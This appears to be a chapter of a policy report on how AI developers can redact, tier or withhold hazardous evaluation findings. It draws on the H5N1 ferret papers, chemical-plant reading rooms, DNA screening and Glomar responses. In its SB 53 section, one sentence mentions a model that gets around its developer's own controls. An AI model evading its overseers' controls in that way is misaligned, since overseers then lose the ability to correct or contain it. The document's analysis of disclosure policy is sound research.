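Companies may sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summarised version of their framework and of their report on each model, "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove material "to not undermine the effectiveness" of their safeguards, or because it is commercially sensitive. The published model report must include high-level descriptions of the results and of the safeguards. A developer need not publish a report for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the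 process.

Measure 10.2 does not require signatories to mark or explain their removals, nor does it list public safety as such among the reasons for a removal. Publishing a laboratory technique that would work with any model does not obviously undermine a safeguard, but a signatory can still leave it out because "high-level descriptions" need not include it. Other parts of the Code partly make up for this. Under Measure 7.7, the AI Office, the EU's regulator for such models, receives the full report with only the redactions that national security law requires. Signatories must also keep detailed descriptions of their tests for at least ten years after the model reaches the market.

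| | What may go | Must the public version explain the gap? | Who gets the original | How long it must be kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of Information Act | Text under nine exemptions | Yes, unless the explanation would do harm | A judge, if one asks for it | Separate rules on records |
| STREAM | Sensitive or proprietary details | Usually by an attestation | An independent third party, for most omissions | No rule |
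| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Trade secrets and details that affect security or public safety | Yes, as far as the reasons allow | Nobody automatically | Five years |
| EU Code of Practice | Details that would weaken safeguards, and commercial information | No | The AI Office | Ten years from the model's release |

California's rule is better than the EU's for the public, because readers learn that something is missing and why. The EU's rule is better for catching a developer that removes too much, because a regulator has the complete report from the start and can compare it with the published one. A legislature could require both.

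### Putting the missing details back

Redaction protects a detail only if readers cannot recover it from somewhere else, and they will look first in the rest of the document. In the redacted sample question from McCaslin and colleagues, a neutral placeholder hides the organism's name, but the placeholder in the answer describes it as viral, and the question mentions what level of biosafety laboratory the work requires. They made up the example, so it reveals nothing dangerous. But suppose a real document contained the same two clues, and an attacker had 60 organisms in mind. If 20 were viruses and 8 of those needed that type of laboratory, the clues would cut the list from 60 to 8.

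Redaction is also harder when several documents describe the same study. A single study might appear in a Californian transparency report, a European summary, a paper by the outside evaluator and a conference talk. If a different person edits each one independently, and each has a 10% chance of missing a given sensitive detail, the chance that at least one document reveals it is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A developer can reduce the risk by using a single list of sensitive details to edit every document about the study, including those its partners publish.

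Withholding individual secrets does not always prevent an outsider from inferring the idea that connects them, because the pieces may already be public. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had no access to classified documents and worked out the principle from published material and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

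These examples seem to support removing more, including passages that are harmless alone. US courts have accepted this reasoning for intelligence work. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court let the agency withhold the names of institutions that had taken part in its research on controlling behaviour, because the names might help someone identify individual researchers. But almost any fact could be harmful in combination with others, so a developer could use this argument to black out a whole report. It is fair to ask the developer which other facts the harmless passage would combine with, and what someone could then do. If a public answer would reveal the harmful combination, the developer can answer in confidence.

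### Errors in the removed part

Redaction can also make a mistake harder to detect, as it did with a botulinum toxin that seemed to resist every existing antitoxin. Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon, of the California Department of Public Health, found the toxin in bacteria from an infant with botulism and reported it as "type H" in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* in October 2013. Scientists normally publish a new gene's sequence with their findings, but after discussions with US government agencies, Barash and Arnon decided to withhold this one until an effective treatment was available.

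The correction appeared online in the same journal about twenty months later, in June 2015. Susan Maslanka and colleagues reported that the toxin was a hybrid resembling the long-known types A and F, and that existing type A antitoxin neutralised it.

The missing sequence may have caused only part of that delay. To test an antitoxin, a laboratory needs the toxin, and therefore the organism or some other way of producing it, which a database entry does not provide. Another group that had obtained the strain published its genome in late 2014, so outsiders without the organism lacked the sequence for a little over a year. With the sequence, specialists anywhere could have compared the new toxin with type A part by part, and more of them would have had a reason to try that antitoxin. Secrecy probably accounts for some months of the delay, up to a limit of twenty, but nobody can say exactly how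 many.

The condition for ending the secrecy made matters worse. The discoverers were waiting for a treatment that already existed, but the people most likely to notice this were outsiders who lacked the sequence. A developer could make the same mistake by promising to publish a technique "once defences exist". It could avoid this by also setting a date to review the decision and giving the removed passage to someone equipped to repeat the test.

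A developer can make errors easier to find by leaving every harmless detail in its report. OpenAI's o3 report gave o3 and an older model, o1, the same score of 59% on the virology test, so the newer model appeared no better at this kind of work. But the report also stated that the models had to pick only one correct answer per question. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder version in which a model must identify all the correct answers. Reed and colleagues report that when SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Because OpenAI had disclosed the format, outsiders could see that the easier version might have hidden the difference, and the disclosure did not help anyone planning an attack.

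## Tiered release: giving the full finding only to some recipients

The developer in the hypothetical laboratory study redacted details that other developers need to repair their filters and other scientists need to repeat the study. *Tiered release* shares such details with them without publishing them. Recipients get more or less detail depending on how much they need and how trustworthy they are.

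### The parts of a tiered scheme

A complete scheme has five parts:

1. The *tiers* match each group of recipients with the details it receives.
2. The *test for admission* settles who belongs to a tier.
3. The *conditions of use* bind the people admitted.
4. The *custodian* holds the material, applies the test and enforces the conditions.
5. The *opening condition* is the date or event that releases the material to the next tier.

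Whether someone needs the full finding is a separate question from whether they can be trusted with it. A virology professor may be entirely trustworthy but have no use for the transcripts, while a small company with the same broken filter and careless security badly needs the details but might leak them.

Conditions of use range from agreements not to share the material to physical restrictions on reading it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list several that other industries already use, including non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire automatically, records of which files each visitor opened, and on-site reading rooms. A non-disclosure agreement lets the developer punish a leak afterwards and a reading room makes copying harder, but people can still remember what they read under either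 condition.

The developer can keep custody of the full finding itself. This is quick, but it lets the developer decide which of its critics may read the evidence. Tiered release also needs a condition for opening the full finding to everyone, since without one it stays secret from all but the chosen recipients. *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), by the US biosecurity advisory board NSABB, suggests that it may be appropriate to delay communicating a dangerous result until countermeasures exist and are widely available. The botulinum case showed that such a condition also needs a review date.

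### The laboratory finding in tiers

Here is one way to divide up the invented finding.

| Layer | Public | Other developers | Vetted researchers | Government evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare conclusion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Size of the effect | Yes, with its uncertainty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test design | General description | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technique | No | Those whose models respond to it | Those repeating the study | Yes |
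| Transcripts | No | No | In a reading room | In a reading room |
| Failed safeguard | That it failed, and how often | Yes, before anyone else | Those who test filters | Yes |

The table gives each recipient only the details their work requires, so a higher tier doesn't always include everything in the tier below. Another developer needs to know today why the filter failed but has no use for a novice's laboratory notes, while a biologist checking the scoring needs the notes but not the details about the filter. If each tier included everything in the one below, both would receive both sets of information, which would increase the hazard by putting each detail in more places than necessary.

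The layers also become public at different times. The developer can publish the cause of the filter's failure once other developers have made their repairs. But if the technique also works on open models, no single event makes it safe to publish, and the developer can probably do no better than set a date when someone must decide again whether to release it. The developer might never publish the transcripts, and it should say so if it expects not to.

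### Bird flu, 2011 to 2012

Publishing a redacted version of a finding and giving the full version only to some recipients is an attractive plan. The US government tried this in a case where the plan could work only if the system for sharing the full version was ready.

In autumn 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reviewed two papers describing changes that let H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human flu. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin the other to *Nature*. The review was a small tiered release. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, eight board members received the manuscripts by courier and were told to protect the information and destroy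 it after review.

In December, the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes the vote as unanimous. The US National Institutes of Health announced at the same time that the government was working on a way to give people with a legitimate need "secure access" to those details (NIH, 2011). The journals agreed to consider redacted versions only if such a mechanism existed. The plan therefore needed a custodian for the details, criteria for who could receive them, and a legal basis for both, none of which it had in December.

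The World Health Organization (WHO) convened 22 experts, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that they agreed unanimously that nobody could set up a redaction process quickly. The group preferred full publication after a delay, though Paul Keim, chair of the NSABB, and Anthony Fauci, head of the US institute for infectious diseases, did not support that preference.

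On 29 and 30 March the board met again to consider revised manuscripts. When members asked about the access mechanism, officials said they had not yet identified one. This time the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) attributes the reversal mainly to new evidence. The majority now thought none of the viruses described was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air, so the papers would not directly enable misuse. They also thought knowing the mutations might help health officials monitor the virus in the wild. The six dissenters concluded that Fouchier's revised paper did enable misuse. They doubted monitoring would benefit soon, because existing systems could not detect a newly transmissible virus before it spread.

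Two board members gave the difficulty of selective sharing as a further reason. Michael Imperiale told GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) that the board had heard that legal and security obstacles would make it impossible to share the papers with "only some people and not others". GBH calls this one big reason why publishing everything seemed important at the board's second review. Kenneth Berns said in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for forwarding the details and that no agency was willing to take on the job.

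These explanations are compatible. The new data made publication look less dangerous, and the lack of a restricted-access tier made redaction look more harmful, because the people who monitor the virus would also have been denied the details. Nobody can say which mattered more, but three changed votes on Fouchier's paper would have produced a tie. The board kept one restriction, advising Fouchier to leave out additional information that would enable someone to build a highly dangerous airborne virus.

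The legal obstacle was largely export control. Such laws limit the shipment of technology that could serve as a weapon, and they can cover information as well as equipment. They also delayed the alternative, open publication. In April, Dutch export rules kept Fouchier from submitting his revised manuscript to *Science*, according to CIDRAP News' *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012). In *NSABB Review of Revised H5N1 Manuscripts* (2012), Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health, announced that he and the US health secretary accepted the board's advice. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

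The minority and the majority agreed that the government urgently needed a way to share sensitive results selectively. Tiered release of AI findings likewise requires a custodian with legal authority to be in place before a finding is made. Otherwise the only options are to publish everything or share nothing, and a hurried board may choose the wrong one.

### Worst cases at chemical plants

The United States had built a working second tier for a different kind of hazard a decade earlier. Under the Clean Air Act, about 15,000 plants that handled dangerous chemicals had to file risk plans by June 1999. Each plan included a worst-case analysis of how far a toxic cloud or explosion could reach and how many people lived within that distance. The Environmental Protection Agency had meant to put the plans online, but security officials objected that attackers could use a searchable national list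 of worst cases to choose targets.

In August 1999, Congress passed the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act, which exempted the worst-case analyses from freedom of information requests while the government wrote rules for access to them. Under the 2000 rules, anyone who shows identification may read the analyses in federal reading rooms. Readers may take notes but not copies. Each month, they may see the files for up to ten plants anywhere in the country, plus those that could affect the area where they live or work. State and local officials can obtain the data for official use. Residents can also get a yes-or-no answer on whether an accident might reach a particular address.

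This arrangement fits the hazard well. The danger lay less in any one file than in the ability to search all of them for the plant with the most neighbours, and a resident worried about one plant doesn't need to do that. The arrangement works badly for people who want to compare plants in order to criticise the industry or its regulator. At ten plants a month, one person would need 125 years to read 15,000 files. The act provided for access by qualified researchers, including those from public interest groups, but they may not pass the data on, which is most of what a campaign group would want to do with it.

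The law also moved information the public already had a right to see into reading rooms, which is a more serious step than declining to publish something new. One drawback is that reading rooms do not lead to published rankings, which can embarrass companies into storing less chlorine. No one can know whether the restriction prevented any attack.

### Designed proteins and DNA screening

In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools for designing proteins could produce variants of dangerous proteins which the screening software of DNA suppliers often failed to recognise. Suppliers use such software to check orders before they make the DNA. The researchers told the makers of the software first and worked with them on repairs. The improved tools caught about 97% of the variants that the researchers judged most likely to work. (All this took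 place on computers, so how many of the variants would really have worked is uncertain.)

They published only after that, and in tiers. The paper gives everyone the problem, the results and the repair in outline. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, an outside body, holds the data and code and sorts them by hazard, from low-risk summaries to the software. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. Experts review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms. The arrangement also provides for releasing material that is no longer hazardous, for a successor if the Initiative closes, and for ongoing funding.

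All five parts are there, and the order of events matters as much as the parts. The defenders who could repair the weakness knew about it before the public did, so the paper appeared when an attacker could gain least from it. Because the custodian is not Microsoft, a scientist who suspects a mistake does not have to ask the people who may have made it. The scheme is weaker for anyone who could not have known to apply early, such as a small DNA supplier with its own screening software. That supplier was still screening customers' orders with unrepaired software while the larger firms were repairing theirs.

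### Software flaws and deadlines

People who find software flaws have the most practice at setting conditions for when a restricted finding becomes public. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, gives a program's maker 90 days to repair one. If the maker meets the deadline, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the repair. The deadline gives defenders a head start and stops the maker from using secrecy to delay the repair.

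In July 2025, Project Zero began testing an additional, earlier tier of disclosure. About a week after reporting a flaw, it publicly names the maker, the product and the date the 90-day deadline expires, but gives no technical details. Many products contain components written by somebody else, and the firms that use these components often learn late that one has been repaired. With the early notice, they know to expect a repair.

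Such a notice creates an attention hazard because it also shows attackers where to look. Attackers already expect a large program such as a browser to contain undisclosed flaws, so a notice that one exists helps them little. A similar notice about the laboratory study, naming the model and the task, would reveal much more. The developer could follow Project Zero's timetable but word its first notice more vaguely.

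Anthropic faced the same problem on a larger scale in April 2026, when its model Claude Mythos Preview proved very good at finding flaws in widely used software. It gave access only to a group of large technology companies and other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair their own flaws first. It also said that over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so it could not publish the evidence for most of its claimed findings.

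Anthropic partly addressed this by publishing *cryptographic hashes* of some of the withheld documents. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document. Changing one letter of the document changes the string, and nobody can feasibly recover the text from the string. Anthropic promised to release the documents once the flaws were repaired. Anyone can then recompute the hashes and confirm that Anthropic had the same documents in April.

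The laboratory developer could also publish hashes of its transcripts and full test report. If it later published the documents themselves, readers would know that it had not altered them since. Until then, a hash shows only that some document exists, not what it contains, and it reveals nothing about documents the developer chose not to hash. A hash of a very short secret can also reveal the secret. If the developer hashed only the name of one organism, an attacker could hash the names of sixty candidates and see which one matched. Adding a long random string to the document before hashing it prevents this.

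### Proposals for AI findings

O'Brien and colleagues propose that a clearinghouse run tiered release for AI, loosely modelled on how security researchers report software flaws. *Finders*, such as developers, contracted evaluators and independent researchers, report a dangerous capability to a *coordinator*, ideally inside the US government. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to *defenders*, who may be agencies, AI companies or others able to act, such as firms that synthesise DNA. The public is told last, so that defenders have as much time as possible.

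In their worked example, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure by itself. The developer tells the coordinator, which tells CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA checks the result and alerts the National Security Council, and the developer tightens its security. Agencies then use the model to find weaknesses that need repair. When an adversary builds a similar model a year later, its attacks have little effect.

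O'Brien and colleagues say that the plan works only if attackers do not yet know about the capability or cannot get a system that has it. The example assumes that this lasts a year. If open models catch up in about four months, as Epoch AI estimates, defenders would have only a third of that year, and power grids and water systems are slow to repair. The proposal also built on reporting rules in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation shows that a clearinghouse needs a statute if developers are to rely on it, though it does not weaken the design itself.

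Kolt and colleagues give criteria for each type of recipient. A government body should be able to keep information secure, understand it and act on it impartially. Independent experts also need good security, along with knowledge of the relevant field and a habit of looking for weaknesses. Other developers receive information only if they contribute some themselves. Reports to these developers and experts could leave out the name of the company that had the problem, to protect its reputation.

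Only governments receive this scheme's top tier, which contains details of how developers build and deploy their models. Evidence of dangerous capabilities goes to governments, participating developers and experts. The scheme therefore divides information mainly by commercial sensitivity, though dividing it by hazard would often give different tiers. Kolt and colleagues partly correct for this by suggesting that developers could report dangerous capabilities to some government bodies and not others. For the laboratory finding, it would make sense to go further and withhold the transcripts from rival developers, however much they had contributed.

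Reciprocity, which lets developers receive findings only if they share their own, gives them a reason to join and stops them from taking without giving. But it can also leave a developer that has never contributed unaware that its filter has the same flaw as others'. That developer's users are as dangerous as anyone else's, and the people they might attack did not choose the company's reporting policy. The developer should still receive warnings about shared weaknesses, even if it receives nothing else from the exchange.

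California already has a confidential tier. Under SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's public records law.

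This gives California a custodian, a test for admission and conditions of use, but no condition for wider release. The statute expressly allows the office or the attorney general to pass incident reports and reports from employees to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. It gives no such express permission for the quarterly summaries. The annual public report, due from 2027, covers incidents but not the summaries. The office must review the incident reports that developers send it, but the statute does not require it to do anything in particular with the summaries. The office could therefore hold a summary containing an early warning that federal specialists would recognise at once, and not pass it on to them.

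The confidential channel is for dangers such as a model that gets around its developer's own controls. The laboratory finding concerns what outsiders could do with the model, so it would probably not enter this tier. A summary of it belongs in the public report that comes with a new model.

For outside evaluators, Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, tied to the EU Code of Practice:

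| Level | Access to the model | Information about the developer's own tests | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Asking questions and reading answers, including with filters switched off | Assertions about the results | Minor updates, low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also retraining the model on chosen data and seeing the probabilities behind its answers | Detailed description of the methods | A significant jump in capability |
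| AL3 | Also full access to its internal workings | Full reports and transcripts | A very large jump, or a release that depends on the result |

The levels are ordered by how much access they give, which makes them simple to write into a contract. It also means that evaluators of the most dangerous models see the most dangerous documents. This is unavoidable, because those models' tests most need checking, but it makes the conditions of use matter most at AL3. Charnock and colleagues let companies mix levels, for example by giving deep access to a model but little information about how they built it. An evaluator of the laboratory study might instead need the full transcripts but only ordinary access to the model.

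At AL1, the evaluator of that study would learn that novices had done better with the model, and perhaps how the developer had elicited that help, but would not see any transcripts. The evaluator could run its own tests but could not check the developer's original test for scoring errors, the sort of mistake that outsiders are there to catch.

### Leaks

Giving the full finding to more recipients makes a tier more useful but also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking the material within a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with ten recipients and 64% with fifty. Some leaks are accidental. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

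The bird flu case also involved a leak. Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, wrote a letter accusing officials of choosing the agenda and speakers for the March meeting so that the board would reverse itself. The letter reached the press within about two weeks. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) quotes its statement that Fouchier had found a further mutation, missing from his manuscript, that made the virus easier to pass between ferrets. This sounded like the information the board wanted left out, though Osterholm would not confirm that. The letter did not identify the mutation, so it leaked the idea but not the data. The leak also made public a serious complaint that the board's official findings had not mentioned, which is a reason not to treat every leak as a pure loss.

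Tiered release can be better than publication even if the finding might leak. In the earlier example, warning other developers about the technique in confidence prevented 25 expected deaths, while publishing it prevented a net 10. A leak would reduce the 25 to 10, because attackers would have the technique but the developers would have blocked it in their own models. Even with a 64% chance of a leak, the confidential warning prevents about 15 deaths on average. This benefit depends on choosing recipients who can act on the warning. If the fifty recipients were interested in the finding but couldn't act on it, a leak would add 20 expected deaths and the warning would prevent none.

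### Slow admission

By 29 March 2012, a hundred days after the National Institutes of Health announced that work on secure access had begun, nobody had received anything through it. Each week of vetting also gives someone else time to discover the same weakness. A custodian could reduce the delay by vetting specialists in advance for each kind of hazard and sending them a finding the day it arrives.

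Reviewers also have little time once they are given access. The EU Code of Practice treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. A reviewer who has five days to read the full file and report on it will mostly confirm what the developer has already said.

### Poorer countries and critics

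Admission criteria favour those who already have resources. Few poor countries have a body that could satisfy all four of Kolt and colleagues' criteria for governments, yet these countries may face the danger first. With H5N1, health officials needed the findings most where the virus circulated. The board worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding information that could protect their people, and that they might stop cooperating. That cooperation included a framework the WHO's members had adopted in 2011 for sharing flu viruses and the benefits that come from them. In a statement of 30 December 2011, included in Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *H5N1 Transmissable Research Key Documents at 1 Jan 2012* (2012), the WHO expressed concern that the new research could undermine the framework. The Geneva meeting concluded that future projects should involve the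 countries the source material came from, according to The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012).

A custodian can sometimes let others use a finding without revealing it to them. If the finding were a list of worrying mutations, a laboratory could send in the genetic sequence of a virus from a sick bird and learn whether it contained any of them, much as a resident near a chemical plant can ask about one address. Someone who sent in thousands of invented sequences could reconstruct the list, so the custodian would have to limit and monitor queries. This arrangement would also make the laboratory dependent on the custodian's goodwill, which a health ministry might reasonably resent.

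A developer that controls who sees the full finding can exclude critics by choosing experts who are competent and careful but also friendly to it. A critic who does get access may have to sign away the right to publish. A fair agreement would forbid reviewers to repeat the hazardous details but let them say that they think the developer's conclusion is wrong. Whoever controls access should also have to give reasons for refusing an applicant, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the refusal was due to security concerns or personal hostility.

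### Governments as recipients

Each of these proposals treats government as a natural recipient of the most sensitive material. But some governments look for software flaws to exploit, and a report that a model can break into power grids would interest an agency that attacks grids as much as one that protects them. Kolt and colleagues list misuse by intended recipients among the hazards of reporting. Their criterion of independence gives some protection, but a body that is impartial between companies can still pass a technique to an intelligence service in the same government.

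A good countermeasure for software flaws is to tell the maker at the same time as the government. The maker can then repair the flaw whatever the agency would prefer, and the flaw loses its value as a weapon. A laboratory technique has no maker who can repair it. In that case, the developer can give a civilian agency's evaluators the size of the effect and the test design, and let them read the technique and the transcripts on the developer's premises without taking copies. This is less convenient for the government, and an agency with legal powers to demand the documents may not accept it.

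Secrecy shared between a company and one government can also make other countries suspicious. *One Study, Two Paths* warns that classifying and controlling research could undermine cooperation under the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. A foreign ministry that learns of a secret file on how AI helps people with dangerous biology cannot tell whether the file is for defence. Admitting specialists from several countries to the same tier would make the file harder to misuse and its defensive purpose more credible, but it would also make a leak more likely.

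## What silence reveals

Redaction and tiered release protect a finding only if outsiders cannot work out what is missing. Sometimes they can infer it from the silence. If a developer has announced after every previous test that its model gives no dangerous help, but announces nothing after the latest one, outsiders, including attackers, will guess that the model now gives such help.

### How silence unravels

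In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed how much such guessing can reveal, according to lecture notes from Duke University (2025). A typical case is a seller who knows more about the goods than the buyer does, but the argument also applies to AI developers. Suppose five developers have measured how much their models help novices, and the results are 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 percentage points of uplift. Each developer wants the public to think its model gives little uplift, and each can prove its result. The public knows the five figures but not which developer has which.

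1. If all five keep quiet, the public can only assume the average, 20 points, for each of them. The developers with 0 and 10 look worse than they are, so they publish.
2. The three silent developers now have an average of 30. The one with 20 looks worse than it is, so it publishes too.
3. The last two have an average of 35, so the developer with 30 publishes.
4. Only the developer with 40 is still silent, and everyone can tell what its figure is.

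Economists call this *unraveling*. If it always happened, a law requiring disclosure would be unnecessary, and no developer could hide a bad result by staying silent.

People can reason in the same way about what a speaker leaves out of a longer presentation. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) imagines a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model costs less over its lifetime. A wary buyer will wonder which charts he left at the office. A reader of a safety report might similarly wonder why a test in last year's report is missing from this year's.

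### Where the argument fails

The Duke notes explicitly assume that the speaker always has the information and listeners know this, and that disclosure has no downside. Neither assumption quite holds for AI findings.

A developer that publishes nothing may not have run the test. Suppose 20 of every 100 models cross some danger threshold, but developers test only half of all models and publish only the safe results. The public then hears nothing about 60 models, of which 50 are untested and 10 have failed. About 10 of the untested models are also over the threshold, so 20 of the 60 are dangerous. A model with no published result therefore has a one in three chance of being dangerous, which is higher than the original 20% but far from certain.

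A duty to disclose could therefore discourage testing unless it comes with a duty to test, a result that lecture notes from the Kellogg School of Management derive for sellers. While disclosure is voluntary, a developer gains by testing. It has an 80% chance of a safe result, which it can publish, and otherwise it can stay silent and pass as untested. If the law makes it publish every result, it will look safe 80% of the time and dangerous 20% of the time, which on average is no better than how the public regards an untested model. This argument leaves out every other reason for testing, such as wanting to know whether the product is dangerous.

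Disclosure also has drawbacks, including the hazard itself if proving a result means revealing methods. Suppose publishing hurts each of the five developers as much as appearing to give 12 more points of uplift would. The developers with 0 and 10 still publish, but the one with 20 would gain only 10 points by separating itself from the silent group, so it stays silent. Unraveling stops there, and a silent developer could have a score of 20, 30 or 40.

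The argument also works only if listeners can check good news. A developer that withholds its methods may be unable to prove that its model is safe, and a sceptical public then has little reason to treat it better than a developer that says nothing. Silence about a strong result is also harder to interpret when the developer is raising money, because it may be glad to have people think its model is powerful.

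These exceptions make silence ambiguous, but they apply least to the largest developers. California's SB 53 requires those companies to summarise their risk assessments, so people know they have something to report. They are also the most likely to make a hazardous finding, and attackers will study their silence most closely.

### Deciding in advance to stay silent

Now suppose the developer tests all 100 models, 20 cross the threshold, and listeners know this. If the developer withholds results for only those 20, listeners can be certain that each of them is dangerous. If it also withholds results for half of the 80 safe models, listeners see 60 models without results, and the chance that any given one is dangerous falls to one third.

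| Safe results the developer keeps quiet about | Chance that a silent model is dangerous | Safe models the public hears about |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80 |
| A quarter | 50% | 60 |
| Half | 33% | 40 |
| Three quarters | 25% | 20 |
| All | 20% | 0 |

Withholding the first 20 safe results lowers the chance that the developer's silence hides a dangerous fact from 100% to 50%. Withholding the last 20 lowers it only from 25% to 20%, so complete silence is seldom worthwhile unless the fact is extremely dangerous.

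The developer has to choose its publication policy before it sees the results. After a safe result, its sales staff will want to announce it, and each exception to the policy of silence makes the remaining silences more suspicious. A developer that decides after testing which safe results to withhold will probably publish the most impressive ones and withhold those close to the threshold, so outsiders will take silence to mean that a result was over the threshold or close to it. The developer could avoid this by deciding at random before each test whether to publish a safe result, or by never publishing results for any task on a fixed list.

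Even a consistently followed policy cannot erase what people already know. If a model is so capable that informed outsiders put the chance of danger at 60%, silence would raise that estimate to 75% under a policy of withholding all dangerous results and half of the safe ones, and would leave it at 60% under a policy of withholding all results.

This protection deprives the public of some reassurance about safe models. The hospital in the earlier example should spend £10,000 on a precaution if the chance of a successful attack exceeds 1%, and the chance for a dangerous model is 5%. Under a policy that also withholds half of the safe results, the chance for each silent model is about 1.7%, so the hospital takes the precaution 60 times instead of 20 and wastes £400,000. Under complete silence, the chance is exactly 1% for every model, and the hospital has no reason to prefer taking the precaution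 or skipping it.

The policy also doesn't warn anyone about the 20 dangerous models, so defenders would have to be warned in confidence. The policy is hard to justify for a bare conclusion that people need in order to protect themselves. It makes more sense for narrower facts, such as which of twenty laboratory tasks a model helps with. The developer can then say publicly that the model gives real help with dangerous biology and stay silent only about the individual tasks.

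### Neither confirm nor deny

US government agencies have a standard reply that works as such a policy, which is to refuse to confirm or deny that they have the records requested. An agency that withholds records under the Freedom of Information Act must usually acknowledge that they exist. But the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, notes that an agency may give this reply when merely acknowledging whether records exist could harm an interest that the act protects.

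Lawyers call a refusal to confirm or deny that records exist a *Glomar response*. According to MuckRock's *Glomar Denial*, the reporter Harriet Ann Phillippi asked in the 1970s for documents about the Hughes Glomar Explorer, a salvage ship built for the CIA to look for a sunken Soviet submarine. ACLU of D.C.'s *Connell v. CIA* explains that the CIA would have revealed its connection with the ship by admitting that it had records.

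A "neither confirm nor deny" reply protects a secret only if the agency also gives it when there is nothing to hide. If the CIA truthfully answered "no records" about every ship it had never used, and refused to answer about one, the refusal would identify the ship. The reply is also useless when everybody knows the answer. OGIS (2024), the federal office that helps people with records requests, recalls that the CIA's first message on Twitter was "We can neither confirm nor deny that this is our first tweet."

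A developer could refuse to say whether any of its models helps with any task on a published list. It would have to refuse even for tasks it had never tested. The list has to be published before testing, because starting to refuse just after a worrying test would reveal the result.

A Glomar response is difficult to challenge. In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), the court noted that a judge has no documents to examine, only the agency's sworn statements explaining its refusal, and may have to read some of those in private. The agency must also explain itself publicly in as much detail as possible, according to FOIA Wiki, but judges are very deferential. In a later case about CIA drone records (reproduced on FindLaw), the appeals court said a justification is sufficient if it appears "logical" or "plausible."

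Refusing to confirm or deny that information exists is convenient, so the practice tends to spread. Wagner's *Controlling Discourse, Foreclosing Recourse* describes how state and local agencies have adopted it since 2013, although it began as a response to extraordinary circumstances. An AI developer is even less restrained, because no law makes it defend the refusal before a judge. It should at least limit such refusals to a short list of topics and give a public reason for each.

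### Secrecy that people know about

A published list is an example of what the political theorist Dennis Thompson recommended for governments. Chinen (2009), in *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*, quotes the dilemma Thompson began with in 1999: citizens cannot evaluate some policies because doing so would defeat the policies. Thompson's answer, as *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* summarises it, includes "second order publicity about first order secrecy". The content may stay secret, but people should know that the secret exists and what rules govern it.

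Blog of the APA (2026), published by the American Philosophical Association, points out that the need for secrecy is not enough to justify it, because secrecy weakens both accountability and self-government. Thompson and Amy Gutmann therefore proposed a stricter standard, which Sagar quotes in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*. A government may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that it is hiding details. Citizens can decide beforehand whether the policy is justified and review the details afterwards. For a developer, this would mean publishing its rules on withholding findings before it runs a test, while outsiders can still object to the rules.

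In *Deep Secrecy*, Pozen (2010) distinguishes secrets by how much outsiders know about their own ignorance. A secret is *deep* if a small group of similarly placed officials conceals even its existence, and *shallow* if ordinary citizens know that they are missing something and have a rough idea of what it is. Most secrets fall somewhere in between. Their depth depends on how many people know that something is missing, what kinds of people they are, how much they know, and how early they learn it.

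If the developer states in its report that it has left out the transcripts of the laboratory study, the transcripts are a shallow secret. If only the five people who ran the study know that it took place, the whole finding is a deep secret. Telling a lawyer and an outside evaluator would reduce its depth more than telling five more engineers from the same team, because the lawyer and the evaluator have different duties and are more likely to object.

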